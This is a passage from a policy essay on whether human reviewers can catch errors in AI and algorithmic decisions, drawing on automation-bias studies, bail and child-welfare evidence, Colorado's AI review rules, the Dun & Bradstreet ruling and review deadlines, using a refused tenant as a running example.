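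CORA clearly helped the physicians, but they did worse with it than if they had accepted every answer it gave. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34 per cent), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10 per cent). The first rate was about 3.2 times the second. It needed to be 7 times the second to match accepting every answer, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

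A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors such a tool should compare the first two rows of the table, while a legislature deciding whether a person should check a machine should compare the last two. The physicians' task was harder than reviewing a refusal, though, because they had to reject the wrong answer and then pick the right one from the remaining options.

Physicians were more likely to give up a right answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Relying on citations was still reasonable, since CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when most raters found a supporting citation and 66 per cent of the time when they did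 not. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may also have been harder.

CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model. In a separate test on similar questions, without physicians, CORA scored 93 per cent when it ran on GPT-5. Reviewers of a system that accurate would reduce its errors only if they were more than 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

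*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises three randomised trials in which doctors had help from GPT-4 or similar AI. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

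Pathologists did worse in another experiment, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the threshold that mattered was 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from their first estimate to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Wrong switches occurred in about 7 per cent of assessments and were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were then further from the truth. These are descriptive figures from a reduced sample, so the difference between 29 and 38 could be due to chance.

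### How automation bias works

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and hospitals long before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that distinguishes complacency (relying on the machine) from bias (adopting its advice without an independent check). The review attributes both to how people divide their attention. A person with too much to do checks whatever seems most likely to be wrong, and so checks a machine that is usually right less often.

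The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer reads the tenant's letters and still upholds the decision to refuse her. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a reviewer never asks how the investigations ended because the system's record has no field for that.

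The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate.

The evidence is less uniform than these results suggest. Researchers ran three experiments to test whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert, the last with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. In the first, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, and the civil servants did not favour the algorithm either. These results count against a special trust in machines, but they don't show how well people recognise wrong advice, because someone could follow bad advice from both sources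 equally often.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers can resist a wrong output if their own judgment is sound. But if the tenant's reviewer already believes that people with violations don't pay their rent, a low score will look like confirmation.

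### Overseeing a discriminatory system

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Each had help from an AI system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

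Gaudeul and colleagues told a conference that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases. They often overruled the AI, but no more often when it discriminated. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that worked on the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

A discriminatory system can still recommend the best candidate, so equal rates for the two systems do not mean that the professionals missed every wrong recommendation. They may also have had no way to see the problem, because discrimination often shows up only when somebody compares many decisions, and each professional saw only a few. The tenant's reviewer, who sees one file, is even less likely to notice that the system scores people from the tenant's neighbourhood more harshly. Audits are better suited to finding this kind of fault.

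HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar hiring experiment by University of Washington researchers. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. The researchers had given the four qualified candidates equal credentials, so participants had no evidence in the files to weigh against a biased recommendation.

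### Judges who override bail algorithms

Bail judges make real decisions, unlike laboratory participants, who risk nothing by following bad advice. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined a bail system in which judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation, and found that most of the judges overrode it badly. The data come from one American city and start in October 2016, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

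An override can be judged by what the defendant did next only if the defendant was free. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. A simple comparison of results would therefore be misleading, so the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes.

They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them chose which recommendations to override no better than chance, so their ratio in the arithmetic above was close to 1. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

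This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced professional will improve on a machine, though it also suggests that some people can. A large company could plant errors to identify its better reviewers, instead of choosing them by seniority.

Public scrutiny doesn't seem to make reviewers better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) looks at judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges seem to have followed the algorithm to protect themselves from blame.

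Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. She used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She thinks judges may face less personal risk in releasing a defendant if the algorithm advised it. If so, a reviewer who sees "do not renew" next to a tenant's score may feel pressure to follow the recommendation even if she understands the score perfectly.

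### Child-welfare screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline, where screeners decide which reports of maltreatment need investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines screeners' decisions after the agency gave them a risk score. The software miscalculated some of the inputs, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

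They could do this because they had other information. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that screeners had access to the correct child-welfare history in the agency's data systems. A screener who saw a low score next to a long history of earlier reports had reason to doubt the score.

These workers were handling real cases, and nobody had designed the errors for an experiment. But although they followed wrong scores less often, they may still have missed many of them. Ignoring a miscalculated score also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since a screener can still send an investigator to the wrong family.

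The difference between the screeners and most of the bail judges probably comes from evidence as much as skill. When a score was based on a wrong fact, the screeners could look up the right one. The judges were predicting how a stranger would behave, which nobody can look up and which statistical methods predict well.

### What helps, and how good the evidence is

A common suggestion is that reviewers should decide before they see the output. Albright's results support this, because a recommendation can't influence a reviewer who hasn't seen it. But the physicians in Chanda's experiment recorded their own answers first and still gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases. The pathologists also abandoned sound first estimates. The 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes found benefits whether the AI's opinion came first or second. Deciding first may therefore reduce the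 AI's influence, but it doesn't eliminate that influence, and none of these results shows how large any reduction is.

Having reviewers record a decision before they see the score has another advantage, which doesn't depend on these experiments. If the tenant's reviewer writes "renew" after reading the letters and changes it to "refuse" after seeing the score, the company has a record of the change and can ask for a reason. If she sees the score first, there is no record of what she would have decided without it.

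When a tenant requests a review, the reviewer can't be completely blind to the decision, because the tenant wouldn't have asked if the company had renewed her lease. The company can still withhold the score and the manager's reasons until the reviewer has formed a view. Colorado's statute doesn't prevent this order, because it requires the reviewer to have enough information about the output but doesn't require the reviewer to start with it.

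Giving reviewers independent evidence has better support. The child-welfare study is observational, but its explanation is straightforward and fits the weaker results from experiments in which participants had no such evidence. But the evidence has to come from outside the system. CORA chose its own citations, and those citations persuaded physicians to give up right answers. A reviewer who reads only the documents a scoring system selected may be just as easy to persuade.

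Practice with a system is not enough to teach people when to distrust it. In an experiment that a group of researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Telling people the right answer after each case ought to help, but whether it does is a separate question. In ordinary reviews nobody can tell them, because a landlord, for example, never finds out whether a tenant he turned away would have paid. A company can plant files whose right answers it already knows, then use them both to count reviewers' mistakes and to show reviewers where they went wrong.

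### From first decisions to review on request

In nearly all of these experiments, people saw an output while making a first decision, and the EDPS also concentrates on oversight before an output takes effect. A review on request differs in several ways, some of which make the reviewer's task easier.

The first factor is who asks for a review. In the opening example, 150 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of the wrongly refused people ask for a review, but only 20 per cent of the correctly refused do. Reviewers then see 90 wrong refusals and 170 correct ones, so they need only be more than 1.9 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one for review to reduce errors. If they still reverse 60 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones, they correct 54 mistakes and add 17. Wrong decisions fall from 150 to 113, compared with 145 if the company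 had reviewed everyone, and the reviewers read 260 files instead of 1,000. If Huq is right that money and education are better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, most of this benefit disappears.

The person who asks for a review can also submit evidence, as the tenant does. Her reviewer then has a document that contradicts the system's record, and is in much the same position as the child-welfare screeners. Such evidence should raise *d*, but it could also raise *f* if some people send in misleading documents and the reviewer has no time to check them.

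Other differences make the task harder. The reviewer on request knows that a colleague has already refused the tenant, so she has two earlier opinions to resist instead of one. She may also find it awkward to tell a manager that he was wrong, a problem the physicians did not have when they disagreed with CORA.

How well the experiments apply therefore depends on the kind of mistake. They are a poor guide to the tenant's original case, in which the reviewer has to compare some letters with a list of violations. They are more useful for the second version, in which all the data are correct but she believes that the score is wrong. If the company can't repair the system and the reviewer has to decide again, he must predict, from much the same facts that the system had, whether she will pay her rent. Most of the bail judges did badly at that kind of prediction.

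### Whether reviewers should have AI help

If people often judge outputs badly, a company might want to give its reviewers a second AI system. The Colorado Department of Law banned this in its August draft.

The best argument for the ban is that two systems can make the same mistake. If both rely on the same record of violations, and it doesn't show that an investigation cleared the tenant, the reviewer gets two recommendations to refuse. Suppose that, in the opening example, a second system would reverse 30 of the 150 wrong refusals and 34 of the 850 correct ones. Its developer could advertise it as about 85 per cent accurate, but a company that followed it would end up with 154 wrong decisions, four more than it started with, because the second system would miss 120 of the first one's mistakes and add 34 of its own.

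Banning reviewers from using AI help can also do harm. In Chanda's study, physicians made 215 mistakes without CORA and 128 with it, so a ban would have meant 87 more wrong answers. That test used dermatology questions and published sources, so it is no basis for expecting the same gain from a tool that reads tenancy files. But models have improved since Llama-4 Scout, and each improvement increases the harm of keeping reviewers from using them. Without AI help, a reviewer with a 200-page benefits file in two languages could easily miss the one relevant page.

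The October draft makes an exception for tools that only organise or summarise information, but it can be hard to tell which tools qualify. A tool that places each letter next to the violation it mentions is organising the file, but one that labels each violation "cleared" or "not cleared" is arguably producing a classification, which the act treats as an output of automated decision-making technology. Either tool could save the tenant. A summary, which the draft allows, could harm her more than either if it left out the letter that clears her. National Law Review's summary of the rules adopted in November doesn't mention AI help for reviewers, so companies should check the final text before they buy such a tool.

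The law would do better to regulate what the tool shows the reviewer and when. Because a recommended result encourages the deference that the review is meant to correct, it would be better for the tool to point to contradictions between documents, with page numbers, that the reviewer can check herself. She should record a provisional decision before seeing the tool's output, then open every document it points to, because CORA's citations show how easily a relevant-looking source can support a wrong answer. It would also help if the tool came from a different developer and had no access to the original score.

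Companies can test this before relying on the tool by giving the same planted files to two groups of reviewers, one with the tool and one without, and comparing both rates. If the tool raises *d* from 60 to 80 per cent while *f* stays at 10 per cent, the reviewers in the opening example would leave 115 wrong decisions instead of 145. If *f* also rises to 15 per cent, they would leave about 158, and the company should not use the tool on files like these unless it considers a wrong refusal much worse than a wrong approval.

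## What information the reviewer needs

Reviewers can catch only the mistakes they can see from the case file, with or without an AI tool to help them read it. The child-welfare screeners, for example, could compare the score with each family's records.

### Six layers of a case file

A full case file has six layers. The table lists what each would contain for the tenant and which mistakes it could expose.

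| Layer | In the tenant's case | Mistakes it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data the system received | A list of violations and two years of rent payments | Entries that are obviously false, such as a date before she moved in |
| Underlying documents | The rent ledger, the complaints and the investigation letters | False data, and facts the company knew but never entered |
| Output and principal factors | "Unlikely to pay", mainly because of the violations | A malfunction, or reliance on the wrong factor |
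| Intended use, limits and error rates | The developer's instructions and test results | Use for the wrong kind of decision, or too much confidence in the score |
| Results in similar cases | Decisions about other tenants with violations | Discrimination, inconsistency or an unjustified threshold |
| New evidence from the person | Her proof that an investigation cleared her | A relevant fact missing from the company's file |

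The list of violations is of little use without the documents behind it, because five violations look the same whether the tenant was at fault for all five or only three. Running the system again on the same list would repeat the mistake. The reviewer could remove the violations the tenant was cleared of and rerun it, which would show whether those entries changed the decision, but not how serious the remaining ones were. To judge that, the reviewer has to read the complaints and letters rather than a code or a one-line summary of the dispute.

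The reviewer also has to know how often the system is wrong, and the developer's overall accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tenants would pay their rent. The system flags 80 of the 100 who would not pay, but also 90 of the 900 who would. It is right about 890 tenants, so the developer can call it 89 per cent accurate. Yet 90 of the 170 tenants it flags, or 53 per cent, would have paid. A reviewer who knows only the accuracy figure will probably trust the system's refusals, even though more than half of them are wrong.

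Colorado's definition of review requires reviewers to understand a system's "material limitations" but doesn't mention error rates. The state's earlier AI act required impact assessments, which might have produced those figures. The new act dropped that requirement, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Some mistakes show up only when a reviewer compares files. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case for $365,000 with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected older applicants. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) explains that the agency could prove this because it could compare the software's outputs across applicants. According to the agency's complaint, one rejected woman reapplied with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The tenant's reviewer could make a similar comparison by reading the files of other tenants with violations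 and checking which of them had their leases renewed.

### What the affected person needs to see

The tenant's reviewer has the proof only because the tenant asked for her data and noticed what was missing. If the company had told her only that she failed its "standards", she might have sent payslips, which would not have addressed the problem. The reviewer would then have had the same incomplete record as the leasing manager.

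Kerry Thornhill's comment to Colorado's rule-writers, published by Contestability, gives an example from hiring. An employer that says it considered "employment information" gives a rejected applicant nothing to investigate. If it says it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can send proof of another job, question how the employer counted, or object to the twelve-month rule. Each response points to a different kind of mistake, and without one the reviewer would have to guess which to look for.

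The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law covered much of this. Besides the score and the reasons, the notice had to disclose any fact that led to an automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. If the company had drawn an inference about the person, it had to state the inference and the data behind it. If it had refused them because information was missing, it had to say what was missing.

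The draft also required a web page or free phone line that immediately gave the system's name, version and developer, and every source of personal data. If a data broker had sold the company a court record, the company had to name both the broker and the court. On request, the person could get the output and every input about her, in a form an ordinary reader could understand.

Under one evidence rule, if the company got a fact from someone else and had no documents to support it, the affected person's statement that it was wrong was enough to establish that. This would help a tenant whose file contains a stranger's eviction. It would help less with violations the company recorded itself. The person affected might also have to argue about whether a violation that really was on her record counts as "inaccurate" once an investigation has cleared her. A reviewer who considers the case afresh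 and reads the letters doesn't have to settle that question.

If Mondaq's reading is right and the October draft dropped the duty to give principal reasons, people would rely more on requesting their data. Because that could take up to 45 days, many would probably request a review before seeing the data.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law is more detailed on the quality of the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

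The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court tied this duty to explain to the right to contest the decision, because people can't use that right properly without understanding the decision.

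An earlier ruling makes the duty harder to avoid. In 2023 the Court held that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A landlord in the EU who followed a purchased score therefore could not assume that signing the decision himself exempted it from the rules.

Neither ruling requires a company to let people check the calculation. The woman could learn that a higher income would have got her the phone contract, but still not know whether Dun & Bradstreet had recorded her income correctly unless she used her separate right to a copy of her data.

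### The Houston teachers

In Houston, Texas, teachers lost their jobs partly because of scores that nobody outside the software company SAS could check. SAS calculated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results and kept its method secret. The school district did not audit the scores, and it told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

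The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let its constitutional due process claim go to trial. He found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. Their expert had more access to the software than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

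A human reviewer with full power to reinstate a teacher would not have solved this problem, because neither the teacher nor the reviewer could have identified a mistake. But due process binds only public bodies, so a private company's tenant could not make the same claim.

### A study of 168 legal cases

Stewart has tried to measure how much a challenge's success depends on access to evidence about the system. He collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged an algorithmic decision before a court, regulator or other formal body, and coded how much access they had obtained. Full access meant they had the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant they had the outputs or could infer a pattern, but lacked the inputs or the logic. A challenge succeeded if it led to a favourable judgment, an injunction, a formal finding against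 the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Only 1 of the 11 resolved challenges without access succeeded, compared with 56 of the 58 with partial access in areas where no immunity protected the defendant. The one success without access came after public outcry and pressure from legislators. All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He concludes that evidence is necessary but not sufficient, because the law must also recognise the claim.

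The gap is very large, but it doesn't show that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong. Government agencies had access in every resolved case they brought, but they choose their cases carefully. Stewart acknowledges this and calls his findings diagnostic, not causal.

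In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim was general. People with a specific claim are more likely to win anyway, so this rule builds part of the result into the definition of access. Stewart did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same answer on access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that another coder would agree. Another of his tables implies 1 success in 13 without access, not 1 in 11.

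The success rates also depend heavily on how the unresolved cases end. In the unlikely event that every unresolved challenge without access succeeded and every one with access failed, the rates would be 64 and 72 per cent respectively.

Stewart also compared the quality of the explanations people received. Among those with access, 34 of 36 succeeded after a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 succeeded after none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access failed. Four cases are too few to prove anything, although the Houston teachers' experience is similar. The study's most useful finding is what people did with evidence when they had it. They checked that the inputs were right, compared themselves with others, or tested how the system responded to a change. Stewart studied formal disputes, not internal reviews, but a reviewer inside a company needs to do the same things.

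### Enough to start a review, or enough to reverse the decision

A person needs much less information to justify a review than to get the decision overturned. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes the triggering standard, which requires her to show a serious possibility of error, from the overturn standard, which requires enough information for the reviewer to reverse the decision. A company that applies the overturn standard before it will open a review is asking the person to do the reviewer's job.

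Huang and Grote examine counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the data would have produced a different result. They describe Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because its record of her debts is out of date. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she can see that hers is already lower. But it could just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would never discover the error. It would be simpler and more reliable for the bank to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is right.

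The choice of counterfactual matters because a company may prefer one that doesn't embarrass it. It can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that one more year of experience would have got him an interview, and leave out that being white would have done so too. It also can't easily list every counterfactual, because a system might reject someone only for a combination of characteristics. If there are three characteristics that an employer may not use, there are seven combinations to test, and if there are ten, there are 1,023. The explanation that the Court of Justice thought might be sufficient in *Dun & Bradstreet* allows this kind of omission if the company alone decides which change to describe.

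Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the system a limited number of their own questions. They also suggest providing case workers who know the system and the field, because people may not realise which facts about themselves matter. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably from lack of iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can contest the prediction only if he, or someone helping him, knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

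Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why an odd explanation is rarely enough to reverse a decision. Suppose an explanation tool shows that the tenant's score would have risen if she had paid late one more time. That makes no sense, so the system is probably wrong about someone with a similar record, but it may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this point for three common explanation methods. By Huang and Grote's standards, such an oddity could justify opening a review but not reversing the refusal.

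According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision even by the company's own standards. One is evidence that the data were incorrect. If the company trusts its system and the corrected data produce a different answer, the company can't consistently defend the original decision.

Disagreement between equally good models is also useful information for the reviewer. A developer makes many arbitrary choices in training a model, and different choices would have produced other models that perform just as well overall. Suppose the developer trains 100 of them, and 70 would refuse the tenant while 30 would renew her lease. Whichever answer her data support, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares. Such disagreement is a good reason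 to look beyond the score, but agreement is weak evidence that the decision is right. All 100 models might refuse the tenant because they were trained on records that leave out how investigations ended.

The last kind is what the paper calls overruling evidence, meaning facts the system never used that would change the answer. Suppose the company renews a lease if the probability that the tenant will pay is above 80 per cent. Based on the system's data, this tenant's probability is 70 per cent, but with the investigation letters it is 88 per cent. The refusal was correct given the system's data, but the letters make it wrong. The company has no model that turns such letters into a probability, so the tenant has to explain why they matter and the reviewer has to judge.

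Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that taking more evidence into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes that whoever uses the evidence weighs it perfectly, but real reviewers don't. They take the company's own standards as given, so their argument doesn't help someone who objects to the 80 per cent threshold itself.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

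An explanation that helps a person contest a decision may still mislead the reviewer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Reviewers influenced in this way would reverse fewer refusals, both correct and incorrect.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own. A standard AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also explained itself by highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and by 9.1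 points with it. The highlighting should have warned the clinicians that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports experiments in which participants solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind reliance on the system when they made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

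These experiments suggest giving the tenant's reviewer a line stating that the score depended mainly on violations recorded on two specific dates, with links to the complaints and letters. The reviewer can verify that in a few minutes. A paragraph on why people with violations tend not to pay would make the refusal sound sensible but give the reviewer nothing to check. The reviewer still has to open the linked documents, because CORA's citations misled physicians. None of the experiments tested reviewers who also had new evidence from the person affected, so the size of any benefit in a real review is unknown.

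### Trade secrets and outside developers

The tenant's reviewer could do little with source code. The inputs, the main factors, the known limits and the underlying documents matter much more, and most of them are not the developer's secrets. Developers often object that disclosure would reveal their trade secrets, but disclosing what the reviewer needs would reveal few of them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes systems that people can't understand because the statistics are too complex from systems that a company deliberately keeps secret. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but the statistics would still be too complex to understand.

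Under Colorado's August draft, a developer could withhold information only if it was a trade secret or otherwise protected by law. The developer had to name the legal authority for withholding it and supply enough information for the company using the system to understand it. A company that withheld information from the affected person had to tell them. These rules discouraged vague claims of secrecy, but they didn't provide for anyone independent to examine the withheld information before the review ended.

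*Dun & Bradstreet* provides for such a check. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that national law can't automatically deny access whenever a business secret is involved. The procedure protects both sides, but it could easily take longer than the time left on the tenant's lease.

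For an ordinary review, it would be quicker to show the confidential material to the reviewer under a duty of secrecy and leave only real disputes to a court. But the tenant can't respond to material she hasn't seen, so the company should at least tell her the substance of anything that counted against her.

The Houston judge instead thought that if a public body's secret scores were incompatible with due process, the remedy was for the body to stop using them for such decisions, and the developer could keep its secret.

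Stewart proposes letting people test a system without seeing inside it. Someone who is refused would have 30 days to request access to a test version, and could run up to 50 queries with different inputs to see how the score changed. If a change that shouldn't matter turned a refusal into an approval, the company would have to justify the difference. Stewart expects few people to use this, since the 200 million Americans with active credit dispute only about 8 million credit report entries a year. The proposal limits queries because unlimited testing could let someone reconstruct the model. Huang and Grote add that it could reveal sensitive information about other people. No one has tested whether 50 is the right number.

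Testing has two other problems. A company could make the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to run surprise checks. A person also can't test the effect of a fact that the system has no field for. If Mary Louis's tenant score ignored her housing voucher, as she alleged, changing every input would not have shown her how counting the voucher would affect her score.

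Other people's privacy restricts the tenant's access more than the reviewer's. The investigation file may name a neighbour who complained about her, and the files of similar tenants contain their payment histories. The reviewer works for the company and can usually read both. The tenant can get the date and substance of the complaint without the neighbour's name, and the number of tenants with similar records who had their leases renewed. A landlord with six tenants can't safely give her that number, because she could work out who those tenants are.

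Often the company doesn't have the information. A landlord who buys a score may receive only a number, while the developer holds the factors behind it. Colorado's draft required developers to provide, where appropriate, instructions for working out the main factors behind a particular output. If one developer built its product on another's system, it had to pass on the other developer's documents. A company that couldn't explain the principal reasons for a refusal was in breach. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that employers couldn't use a tool for Colorado decisions if its vendor couldn't supply those reasons.

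The draft was more lenient about the system's version and the types and sources of data, which the company had to disclose only "to the extent" that the developer had given it the necessary information. Before buying the score, a careful company would therefore sign a contract that requires the developer to supply this information and to answer a reviewer's questions by a deadline. A small landlord has little power to negotiate such terms, which is a good reason for the law to impose them on developers directly.

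The company also needs a record from the day of the decision. If the developer has since updated the model, or a credit agency has changed the tenant's file, running the system again may produce a different score for reasons unrelated to her objection. The draft required review records, but not a working copy of the model version that produced the score. Stewart would require tests to use that version and test logs to be kept for three years. If the company had lost the evidence, the law would presume that the missing evidence supported the person who was refused.

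## Whether a 30-day deadline is workable

Even if the company has kept all the evidence, somebody has to collect it. The tenant's reviewer may need the investigation letters from another office, an answer from the developer and a corrected court record. A deadline has to leave time for that, but if it is too long, the tenant will have moved out before she gets a decision.

### Time limits in existing rules

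The table lists time limits for several kinds of review. The health insurance, credit-report and Medicare rules apply whether or not anyone used AI.

| Rules | Time to decide | Extension | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | One month | Two more months for complex or numerous requests, with reasons | The person can complain to the data protection authority or sue |
| Platform Work Directive | Two weeks | None | No automatic change to the decision |
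| Colorado, August draft | 10 days to acknowledge, 45 to decide | None | No automatic change to the decision |
| US employer health plans | 72 hours if urgent, 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it | None for most plans | The patient can usually go straight to an outside reviewer or a court |
| Medicare Advantage | 72 hours if urgent, 30 days for treatment, 60 days for payment | Up to 14 days in some treatment cases | The case goes to an outside reviewer automatically |
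| South Korea, automated decisions | 30 days | Yes, for a good reason | No automatic change to the decision |
| EU out-of-court disputes with online platforms | 90 days | Up to 90 more if highly complex | No automatic change to the decision |
| US credit-report disputes | 30 days | 15 more if the person sends new information | The agency must delete what it can't verify |
| Medicare hearings | 90 days | Only if the person appealing agrees | The person appealing can move to the next level |

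South Korea comes closest to a 30-day deadline for reviewing automated decisions. Since March 2024, its privacy law has let people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, and the organisation must then normally set the decision aside or have a person decide again. The GDPR's one-month deadline is similar, but a company can extend it to three months by explaining within the first month why it needs longer.

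US health-plan rules set the deadline by how much harm a delay would do. A patient whose health is in serious danger gets an answer within 72 hours, while one disputing the bill for treatment already received may wait 60 days, even if the bill is easy to check. This is sensible because a difficult case can still be urgent.

Colorado kept its 10-day and 45-day deadlines when it redrafted the rules. Mondaq lists both in the October draft, and Staney reports them in the adopted rules. In August the Colorado Department of Law provided no default rule for a missed deadline, so if day 45 passed without an answer, the refusal stood. The Attorney General could act against the company, but the company would usually have 60 days after his notice to fix the violation. A review due on day 45 could therefore arrive on day 105, or later, without a penalty.

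The time limits also add up when another organisation holds the data. Suppose the company refused the tenant because of a credit agency's record. The company may take 30 days to notify her, and under the October draft it has 15 more to tell her who holds the record. The agency then has 30 days to investigate. If she waits for its answer before she requests a review, the company's reply may come 120 days after the refusal. Crenshaw asked the state to lengthen the 15-day step to 45 days, because a company can't trace every supplier's data so quickly. With that change, the reply could come as late as day 150.

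She could save time by requesting the review while the agency is still investigating, but then the reviewer may have to decide before the corrected record arrives. The August draft addressed this only by requiring a stay "where possible" while the company corrected wrong data. It set no separate deadline for the company to tell her the result after rerunning its decision on the corrected data.

### Thirty days in credit reporting

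Americans have disputed credit reports under a 30-day limit for decades, which makes these disputes the best available test of one. The law has a strong default rule, and the procedure looks simple:

1. A person tells a credit agency, such as Equifax, Experian or TransUnion, that an entry is wrong.
2. Within five business days the agency sends the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, usually a bank or a debt collector.
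3. The supplier investigates and replies.
4. The agency keeps, corrects or deletes the entry within 30 days of the dispute. It gets 15 more days if the person sends relevant information in the meantime, unless it has already found the entry to be wrong or unverifiable.

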